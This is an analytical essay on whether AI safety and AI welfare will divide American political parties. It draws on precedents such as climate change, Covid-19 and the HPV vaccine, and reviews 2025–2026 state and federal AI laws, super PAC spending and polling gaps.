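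This method can show that public concern about climate moved with leaders' statements. It is weaker at showing which caused the other, since leaders may speak more about climate when they expect the public to listen. Nine years of quarterly figures also give only about three dozen data points, which is few for testing several causes at once. A single measure for the whole public can't detect partisan sorting.

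Merkley and Stecula (2020) looked at the parties separately and argue, in *Party Cues in the News*, that Republican voters became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democratic politicians. They measured skepticism with nearly 200 polls and used a computer to find party leaders' messages in news coverage. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. This time series has the same weakness as Brulle's, because Democrats may talk most about climate when Republicans are fighting them over it. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on 3,000 Americans that varied the party cues people read. Because the cues were randomly assigned, voters' opinions couldn't have caused them. But the participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and an experiment like this can't reproduce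 twenty years of news.

In *Debate*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, the two political scientists go further and argue that there is little evidence that the organized misinformation campaign meaningfully reached the public. The news coverage that Krosnick and colleagues analyzed partly supports them. Between October and December 1997, 61 percent of newspaper stories and 79 percent of television stories on global warming contained a claim that it was real, while only 15 and 8 percent contained an expression of doubt. Yet the share of strong Republicans who expected future warming fell from 66 to 55 percent. They could have been reacting against Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, the treaty's main public champions, or listening to Rush Limbaugh and other conservative radio hosts, whose programs the study did not count.

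In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Michael Tesler (2017) compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also doubt. Conservatives who followed the news closely were much more skeptical of climate change than other conservatives were, but no more skeptical of evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, their doubts about both should look alike. Tesler also compared periods and countries in which leaders said different things, and ran an experiment. In all three tests, opinion on warming shifted with leaders' messages. This is the best evidence that leaders shaped opinion on warming rather than followed it, because the tests have different weaknesses and agree.

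Republican leaders have sent different messages on climate change. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had proposed laws to cut emissions. Axios (2018) quotes Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale as saying that Republican belief in climate change peaked during McCain's campaign and had dropped by 14 percent by 2010. Belief may have dropped because Republicans no longer heard a trusted leader support climate policy, or because they began hearing President Obama support it. The recession was also reducing concern about all environmental problems.

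The explanations are partly compatible, since think tanks may have persuaded Republican politicians, and voters may have learned from the news where those politicians stood. It is unclear how much of Republican voters' doubt came from trusting their own leaders and how much from distrusting the other party's. Guber suspects that Gore also emboldened the opposition when he drew attention to the danger. If distrust was the main cause, a prominent Democrat could reduce Republican support for AI safety by championing it, even if no Republican leader responded.

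### Covid-19

Covid-19 divided the parties within weeks. In *Elusive Consensus* (2020), Jon Green and colleagues studied what members of Congress tweeted in the first months of the pandemic. They measured division by how accurately a computer could identify a member's party from a tweet's text and date. By this measure, division peaked in mid-February 2020, a few weeks after the first confirmed American case and about a month before the first statewide stay-at-home order. Democrats tweeted about the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans put more emphasis on China and businesses.

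The parties' messages were clearly different but didn't conflict. A voter could agree with both a message about Chinese secrecy and one about hospital beds. Still, the messages gave each party's supporters a different idea of what kind of problem the virus was. News coverage became political almost as quickly, as Hart and colleagues showed.

The public's behavior then diverged. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan Differences in Physical Distancing*, used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day. Between March 9 and May 29, people in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 reduced their movement and their visits to nonessential businesses 14 percent less than people in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote predicted its behavior better than its case numbers, population density, income, or mix of ages and races. The gap also widened over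 time, when local experience of the disease should have narrowed it. Both findings weigh against the alternative explanation that the virus struck crowded Democratic cities first, so people elsewhere had less reason to stay home.

Canada faced the same virus without the same division. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley et al., 2020) found no members of parliament playing down the pandemic in its early stages, and found that supporters of different parties took it about equally seriously. The comparison doesn't prove that leaders made the difference, since the two countries differ in many other ways, but it shows that a frightening disease and costly restrictions are not enough to divide voters by party.

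American politicians probably weren't following their voters in February 2020, when most people had barely thought about the virus, but they could have been guessing how those voters would react to closing businesses. President Trump had a more personal reason to play down the danger, because he was running for reelection on the strength of the economy.

### Issues that divided little or late

Ozone depletion resembled climate change in several respects. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Industry disputed the science. The remedy was regulation and then an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. President Ronald Reagan considered most environmental regulation a burden, but his administration helped negotiate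 the protocol over the objections of some of its own officials, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0.

Two things made agreement on the Montreal Protocol easier. The cost fell on a small number of chemical companies, and DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. Republican voters also heard the case for the treaty from a Republican president, Ronald Reagan. The Kyoto Protocol had neither advantage, because it threatened to raise energy prices across the whole economy and its advocates were Clinton and Gore.

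Ozone caused some partisan conflict. In 1995, after Republicans won the House, several of them proposed repealing or delaying the ban on CFCs and held a hearing with scientists who doubted the danger. The effort failed. Companies had already spent money on substitutes, and few voters noticed the argument.

Many Americans oppose genetically modified food, but opinion doesn't divide by party. *The New Food Fights* (Pew Research Center, 2016) found that Americans disagreed about whether such foods were bad for health, but that Democrats and Republicans held similar views. Activists who distrusted large seed companies led much of the campaign against the foods, which might have made it a Democratic cause. But Democratic senators from farm states defended growers, and the Obama administration supported the technology. In 2016 Congress required food companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients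 and overrode stricter labeling rules in states such as Vermont. Members of both parties voted on each side, and Obama signed the law. It is one of the closest precedents for a federal law that preempts state rules on AI, and it passed without making the technology a partisan issue.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed likely to cause a similar controversy in the early 2000s. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested how people would react as they learned about it. Most of the more than 1,800 Americans in the experiment had heard little or nothing about it. Some gave their opinion without reading anything, and others first read a short, balanced description of possible benefits and risks. Among those who read nothing, people with different values judged the technology much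 alike. Among those who read the description, people who favored individual enterprise and respect for authority became more convinced of the benefits, while people who favored equality and collective responsibility became more worried about the risks.

The experiment involved no politicians, so it shows that people can divide over a technology without cues from leaders. It measured participants' values rather than their party, but in the United States the first set of values is more common among Republicans and the second among Democrats. However, the public never split over nanotechnology. No disaster brought it to voters' attention, no costly rule gave a party reason to object, and most people never read even as much about it as the two paragraphs Kahan and colleagues gave their participants. An issue can therefore have the potential to divide the parties for years without doing so.

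The two vaccines offer the closest comparison. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex, and both can cause cancer. Health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all American infants in 1991, and most states soon required it for schoolchildren, some of them for adolescents as well. It caused little political argument. The HPV vaccine came out in 2006, and within a year legislators across the country were fighting over proposals to require it for girls.

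Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) attributes the conflict over the HPV vaccine to the way it was introduced. The manufacturer, Merck, sought fast approval for girls and women only, then campaigned for states to make the vaccine compulsory. As a result, parents heard about it from politicians and advocacy groups, in news stories about sex and parental rights, whereas most parents in the 1990s had heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from a pediatrician. The conflict was as much within the Republican Party as between the parties. In February 2007 the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, and the state's Republican legislature overturned the order within months.

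Kahan's explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two vaccines can't settle it. Doctors usually give the HPV vaccine at age 11 or 12 and the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, so parents may have been more likely to connect the HPV vaccine with sex regardless of who told them about it. By 2006, the internet had also made it easier to organize against a vaccine.

### The cases compared

The table compares these issues with AI safety and AI welfare on five conditions that might lead an issue to divide the parties. The entries are judgments, and a question mark means the evidence on AI is too thin or too recent for a firm judgment.

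| Issue | Who spoke first | Who bears the cost of the remedy | Does the remedy offend one party's values? | Salience | Attached to an existing quarrel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Scientists, then leading Democrats | Energy companies and their customers | Yes, it means regulation and treaties | Usually low, with peaks | Yes, over environmental regulation | Divided over two decades |
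| Covid-19 | Health officials, then both parties with different messages | Almost everyone | Yes, it restricts business and personal freedom | Very high | Yes, over Trump's presidency | Divided within weeks |
| Ozone | Scientists, then a Republican administration | A few chemical companies | Somewhat | Moderate, briefly | Weakly | Little division |
| Genetically modified food | Companies and regulators, then activists | Seed companies, farmers, food producers | Not clearly | Low | Weakly, over corporate power | Little division |
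| Nanotechnology | Scientists and companies | Hardly anyone so far | Untested | Very low | No | No visible division |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Health officials and doctors | Insurers and public programs | Hardly | Very low | No | Little division |
| HPV vaccine | Manufacturer and state politicians | Insurers and public programs | Yes, for many religious conservatives | High, briefly | Yes, over sex and parental rights | Partly divided, also within one party |
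| AI safety | Researchers and company leaders | Mainly AI companies (?) | Depends on the remedy (?) | Rising (?) | Several, pulling in different directions (?) | Open |
| AI welfare | Philosophers and other researchers | AI companies and users (?) | Possibly both parties' (?) | Low | Possibly abortion or animal rights (?) | Open |

A link to an existing dispute best distinguishes the issues that caused serious political conflict. All three of them touched a dispute that already divided people, while the other issues did so weakly or not at all. Salience alone explains less, since voters divided over climate change even though they paid little attention to it in most years. The burden an issue places on people is also a poor guide by itself, since hepatitis B and HPV vaccination placed much the same burdens on the same people but led to different levels of conflict.

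With seven past cases and five conditions, however, many explanations would fit equally well. Anyone filling in the table also knows the outcome of each case, which can influence their answers. If Republicans had fought the ozone treaty, it would look like an obvious offense to their values. If genetically modified food had divided the parties, someone could easily have described it as an extension of the old dispute over corporate power.

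Selection bias is also a problem, because scholars mostly study the issues that divided the parties. Several of the studies above concern climate change, while very few political scientists have written about issues such as bicycle helmet standards. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 100 technical issues, and the remedy was costly to a powerful industry in 40 of them. The parties divided over 8 of those 40 and over 2 of the other 60. A scholar who studied only the 10 divided issues would find a costly remedy in 8 of them and might conclude that costly remedies usually divide the parties. In this example they did so only 20 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for the other issues. Cost would still matter, but most issues with a costly remedy would stay out of party politics.

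Nobody knows how often technical issues divide the parties, because there is no complete list of the issues that could have, and pollsters seldom ask about the ones that did not. Scholars do discuss a few issues that did not divide the parties, but these are unusual, because scholars chose many of them for their resemblance to climate change.

An issue's place in the table can change too. In 1990, global warming would have been among the issues that had not divided voters. Guber's surveys from that year show almost no difference between the parties on any of the six environmental problems. The agreement between Democratic and Republican voters on AI in 2026 could therefore last or give way to a partisan divide.

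### Where AI safety and AI welfare stand

Some of the first people to warn the public about advanced AI were building it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Oil companies did nothing similar in the early years of the climate debate. No politician is identified with AI safety as Gore was with climate change. That could change quickly if one of the Democrats now preparing to run for president made AI safety a central theme. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republican voters might then turn against it even if their own leaders said nothing against it.

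As with ozone, the direct cost of AI safety rules would fall on a few large companies. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, while an AI company barred from training a more powerful model would have no equivalent. A requirement to test a few very large models would hardly affect most voters, but a long halt to development could affect investors, pension funds and businesses that depend on better systems. Whether the costs are distributed more like those of the Montreal Protocol or those of Kyoto therefore depends on which rules lawmakers propose.

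Different remedies also affect different political values. Licensing and international limits conflict with the same Republican commitments to free markets and national sovereignty that McCright and Dunlap describe in the climate debate, but rules to protect children or keep dangerous technology from foreign rivals appeal to many Republicans. Some Democrats might object to safety measures that gave the security services more power over research. Because AI safety covers all of these remedies, the parties could agree on some of them even if they split over others.

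AI safety looks most likely to become partisan by being drawn into existing political disputes, although it is uncertain which of them will matter most. A dispute over regulating business would divide the parties along familiar lines. Disputes over the power of technology companies cut across party lines because many Republicans also distrust those companies, and the fight over preemption has set Republican governors against a Republican president. Alliances over genetically modified food were similarly mixed, and that issue never became partisan. But Covid-19 suggests that mixed alliances might not last in an emergency. If an AI system caused a disaster a few months before a presidential election, the public might first hear about it from candidates blaming each other.

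AI welfare is harder to classify because the public debate has barely begun. Philosophers and other researchers raised the issue, most voters have had no reason to think about it, and few proposed remedies would burden anyone much yet. In these respects it resembles nanotechnology in 2009, and people may likewise disagree as soon as they learn more. Protection for AI systems could offend religious conservatives who believe that only humans have souls, but it could also offend people on the left who see it as a favor to technology companies. If activists tied AI welfare to abortion, it might follow the party lines of that dispute, though it isn't clear that opponents of abortion would want to extend moral status to machines. Tying it to animal rights might attract different supporters.

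The two vaccines suggest that how people first encounter an issue may matter. If people first learn about AI welfare when a company lets a chatbot end abusive conversations, most may regard it as a minor product feature. But if they first learn about it through a campaign over whether a machine can be a legal person, they will hear about it from politicians and advocacy groups, as parents did with the HPV vaccine.

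## Where party leaders and lawmakers stand on AI risk

The two most recent presidents took opposite positions on AI safety, but members of Congress and state legislators have not divided as clearly along party lines. Joe Biden, a Democrat, ordered the largest AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Less than six months later, all but one of the Senate's Republicans voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from their own party's budget bill.

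### Federal orders and votes

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to report the results of their safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so a Republican could object to it without believing that AI was safe.

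In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill 215 to 214, with no Democratic support. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. On July 1 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had briefly negotiated a five-year version, proposed removing the provision, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only no vote.

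That count overstates how much senators agreed, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Still, Republican leaders could not get their own senators to accept preemption, and they soon failed again. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) count two failed attempts to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against preemption from the right.

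Trump then signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. It also directed David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's chief AI adviser, to help draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress. The framework would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety. Sanders and Schneier argue that the order undermined the Republicans' claim to be the populist party because it favored wealthy technology companies over consumers. Blackburn responded with a large bill of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

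In 2026 the Trump administration began to promote voluntary safety measures for AI companies. Trump signed an order in June that relied on voluntary review. In September, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

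The Accord narrows the difference between the parties' leaders. A Republican president endorsed outside audits two months after Illinois Democrats wrote them into law, and the leaders now disagree largely over whether the government should require the audits. Republican voters might therefore hear a case for AI safety from their own president, as they did with the ozone treaty. However, the commitment is voluntary, so a company or a president could abandon it.

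### Republicans against the White House

Some of the strictest proposals on AI have come from Republicans. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would require the most advanced AI systems to go through a federal testing program before release. Developers that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. A month later, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public wants it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. Susan Rice, who had worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses, also signed the statement.

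In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" and attacked preemption as a gift to technology companies. The state Senate passed a version in 2026, but the Republican leaders of the state House preferred to leave the subject to the federal government.

A Utah bill divided Republicans over AI safety itself. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced the bill, which would have required large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and protecting children. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. Much of the bill resembled a law that California Democrats had passed a few months earlier. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not become law.

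The White House's preference for a single national standard doesn't fully explain the letter, because it had promised to leave child safety to the states and Fiefia's bill was partly about child safety. Both sides were Republican, so a Utah voter who wanted to follow the party would have had to choose between a local lawmaker and the president.

House leaders sided with the president. When several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about competition from China and said companies had a responsibility to make their systems safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Hawley and DeSantis have support within the party, but they don't decide which bills reach a vote in Congress.

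### Lawmakers in the states

The parties already disagreed on AI regulation before most politicians had said much about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

| Officials who said government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
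|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Partisan gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap halved in a year because Republicans moved toward the Democrats. Officials of both parties expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but differed more over remedies. Democrats were more likely to favor rules on safety and fairness, as well as higher corporate taxes and a stronger social safety net. Officials' general views about government probably explain much of the gap, since if they had disagreed about AI's dangers, they would have given different answers about its effects.

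These officials had little reason to hold firm opinions. Only 30 percent thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt they didn't know enough to make them. The second survey ended before Biden signed the federal order, so it shows what Republican officials thought before their national leaders had taken a side.

State legislators have since voted on detailed bills. California's SB 1047, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. Technology companies and investors then campaigned against it, and in late August it passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. At most one Republican senator voted against the bill in May, but the nine no votes in August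 equaled the number of Republicans in the chamber, which suggests that the Senate had split nearly along party lines.

But Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, partly out of concern for the state's technology industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

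In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which required less of companies than SB 1047. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't make them liable for catastrophes in the way SB 1047 would have. The state Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it.

New York's RAISE Act had much more Republican support. When it passed in June 2025, Democrats in the state Senate voted for it 37 to 1 and Republicans 21 to 0. In the Assembly, Democrats voted for it 95 to 0, while Republicans were closely divided, with 24 in favor and 22 against. Among Assembly members who voted, support was 48 percentage points higher for Democrats than for Republicans, although a narrow majority of Republicans also backed the bill.

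New York and California may differ partly because fewer people were fighting over the New York bill when legislators voted. The fight came after the vote, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, another Democrat, signed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The three states' laws show that Democratic governors have become more willing to sign such bills. Newsom rejected a strict bill in 2024 and Hochul weakened one in 2025, but by election night in November 2026 Pritzker was boasting of "the toughest AI regulations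 in the country" (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026). Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so these laws don't show what a Republican governor would do with a similar bill.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have tried to keep allies in both parties. They donate mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

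Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go toward elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

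The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so the industry could claim to have punished a co-author of a safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

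After that, the two networks grew cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A campaign finance researcher at Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and the threat to jobs.

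Most of the candidates they backed in close races did badly in November. The table shows seven races that involved AI money, with figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
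| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her in November | Don Davis (Democrat) |
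| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

Public First, the network that wants more AI regulation, supported Republicans in Alabama and Nebraska and opposed one in Colorado. A Republican who favors safety rules can therefore find a wealthy backer, and so can a Democrat who opposes them. This gives politicians in both parties a reason not to adopt a party line.

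White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI committees together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total mostly reflects one race. White also found that the largest crypto committee had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which shows how backing favorites can make such spending look effective.

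It is hard to tell how much AI affected these results, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and won both houses of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes them partly to opposition to data centers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, are more cautious. They cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but higher shares said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They report that a committee backing candidates who favored AI and data center regulation won all six of its races. If each of those candidates had an 80 percent chance of winning anyway, all six would have won about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

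### What Democrats campaigned on

Democratic campaigns treated the technology industry as a partisan target in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that 136 races for Congress or governor featured advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates, the campaigns spent $60 million on them, or about $440,000 per race. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in making the change look large, but the trend would disappear only if its findings were wrong by a wide margin.

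These advertisements most often linked technology companies and data centers to high prices or to corruption in Washington, and portrayed Republicans as the industry's servants. In South Carolina, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Few of the advertisements were mainly about the risk of losing control of AI. The victory speeches that Hendrix collected follow the same pattern. Sherrod Brown of Ohio said, "I do not work for data centers." But Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology executives who warn that their own products risk human extinction, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia included AI safety in a list of matters too important to leave to Trump and "a few of these tech bros".

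Warner's remark shows how AI safety could become a Democratic issue even if the arguments about it don't change. It presents safety to voters as one of the things Trump has got wrong, along with data centers and jobs. Some Republicans who also worry about extinction may then become less willing to say so.

Democrats have not agreed on what to do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would lead to comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, had co-sponsored the June preemption draft, which combined a pause on state laws with federal safety rules. On this issue,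 Steve Bannon is closer to Sanders than Trahan is.

### Amodei, Sacks and who should slow AI down

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI developers to slow down. Sacks replied that nothing was stopping them, because Anthropic and its rivals were themselves the frontier developers. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Bolt (2026) told conservative readers that the reply exposed the companies' request for government action as a pretense.

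Sacks's reply is weak because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. If the companies slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Saunders noted that the labs had asked for help with this and that Congress already had a suitable bill. House leaders had instead scheduled a vote on who should pay for the electrical equipment that data centers need.

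By October, a safety bill that Sacks said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his objection, which was narrower than the September reply. The bill would have applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the bill's threshold. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies truly at the frontier. On this point, the two sides disagreed about where to set the threshold, which negotiators can usually resolve by compromise.

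Amodei published a fuller plan in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed outside testing, a government power to block dangerous training runs, and a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. The limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Anthropic already applied a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

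Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company was trying to write rules to hold back its competitors. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported that Elon Musk, one of the Republicans' largest donors, had backed Amodei's September call, as had the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

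A left-wing Democrat who distrusts large companies could make the same charge of regulatory capture, and the dispute doesn't start from a party difference. It could still become partisan, because Sacks speaks for a Republican administration and Amodei will now be asking for help from a Congress that Democrats control.

### Between the parties or through them

Until about the middle of 2026, the main dispute over AI risk was among Republicans. They defeated their own leaders' attempts to preempt state AI laws, the White House intervened most directly against a state safety bill in Republican-led Utah, and Hawley and Blumenthal wanted stricter federal testing than either party's leaders did. Democrats also disagreed, less openly, about how much to ask of companies that bring jobs and tax revenue to their states.

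Since then the parties' national leaders have moved apart. Trump and Johnson favor voluntary commitments, while Democratic governors claim credit for mandatory rules and Democratic candidates campaign against the industry. This fits NOTUS's June count, which found most Republicans in Congress positive about AI and most Democrats critical. But being critical of AI can mean opposing a data center, and many of these statements don't show whether a lawmaker would vote for safety tests.

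The first premise of the prediction is therefore only partly true so far. Leaders have reasons to take opposite sides, and they mostly have done so on the conduct of technology companies. But Republicans still disagree among themselves about protection against catastrophic risk at least as much as the two parties disagree with each other, and the Accord and the Obernolte–Trahan draft show that some compromises remain possible.

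The new Congress could change this quickly. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects Democrats to want strict regulation and Trump to veto it, and hopes they will settle on a lighter law. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer that outcome. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. If they negotiate for those votes, a safety law could pass with support from both parties. But they might prefer to send Trump a bill he is sure to veto and campaign on it in 2028. Republicans such as Hawley would then have to vote publicly with either the president or the Democrats, and voters who had never heard of the bill would learn their party's position.

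## What polls show about party differences on AI risk

In most polls from 2026, majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but the partisan gap ranges from zero to more than 20 points. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington research group, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and found gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), called partisan differences "negligible". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults that began less than a week later. In it, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points.

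Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The institute's poll included only about 350 people from each party, so a different sample could easily have shown a gap of 10 points instead of 2, but is very unlikely to have shown one of 22. The way Annenberg grouped respondents doesn't explain it either. It counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party, which usually makes gaps smaller.

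Press accounts have made the parties look closer than they are. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure", and that the partisan gap on this issue "shrinks to almost nothing". But in the survey it was describing, conducted by Annenberg in the spring, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. Those are majorities of both parties, but they are 24 points apart, and the article gives both figures further down. Annenberg's own release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), quotes an analyst who says the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue" because majorities of both parties share it.

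The institute's report also understates the gaps between the parties. It lists the widest as 11 points, on restricting AI exports to rival countries. But its full results, in *AI Toplines* (2026), show a 17-point gap on a question that made people choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban.

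Its figures on formal safety reviews caused further confusion. The report puts support at 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans, while a USA Today article that appeared in the Miami Herald as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans. Both pairs are correct because the institute asked about formal reviews twice. The report's figures come from a question about an executive order that White House officials were considering, and the article's come from a question that offered a choice between a review like the one for new drugs and "light-touch oversight".

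| Survey and question | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute: powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Institute: support a bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Institute: support the formal review White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | 2 points (Republicans higher) |
| Institute: prefer a drug-style review to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
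| Institute: prefer a temporary ban to no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
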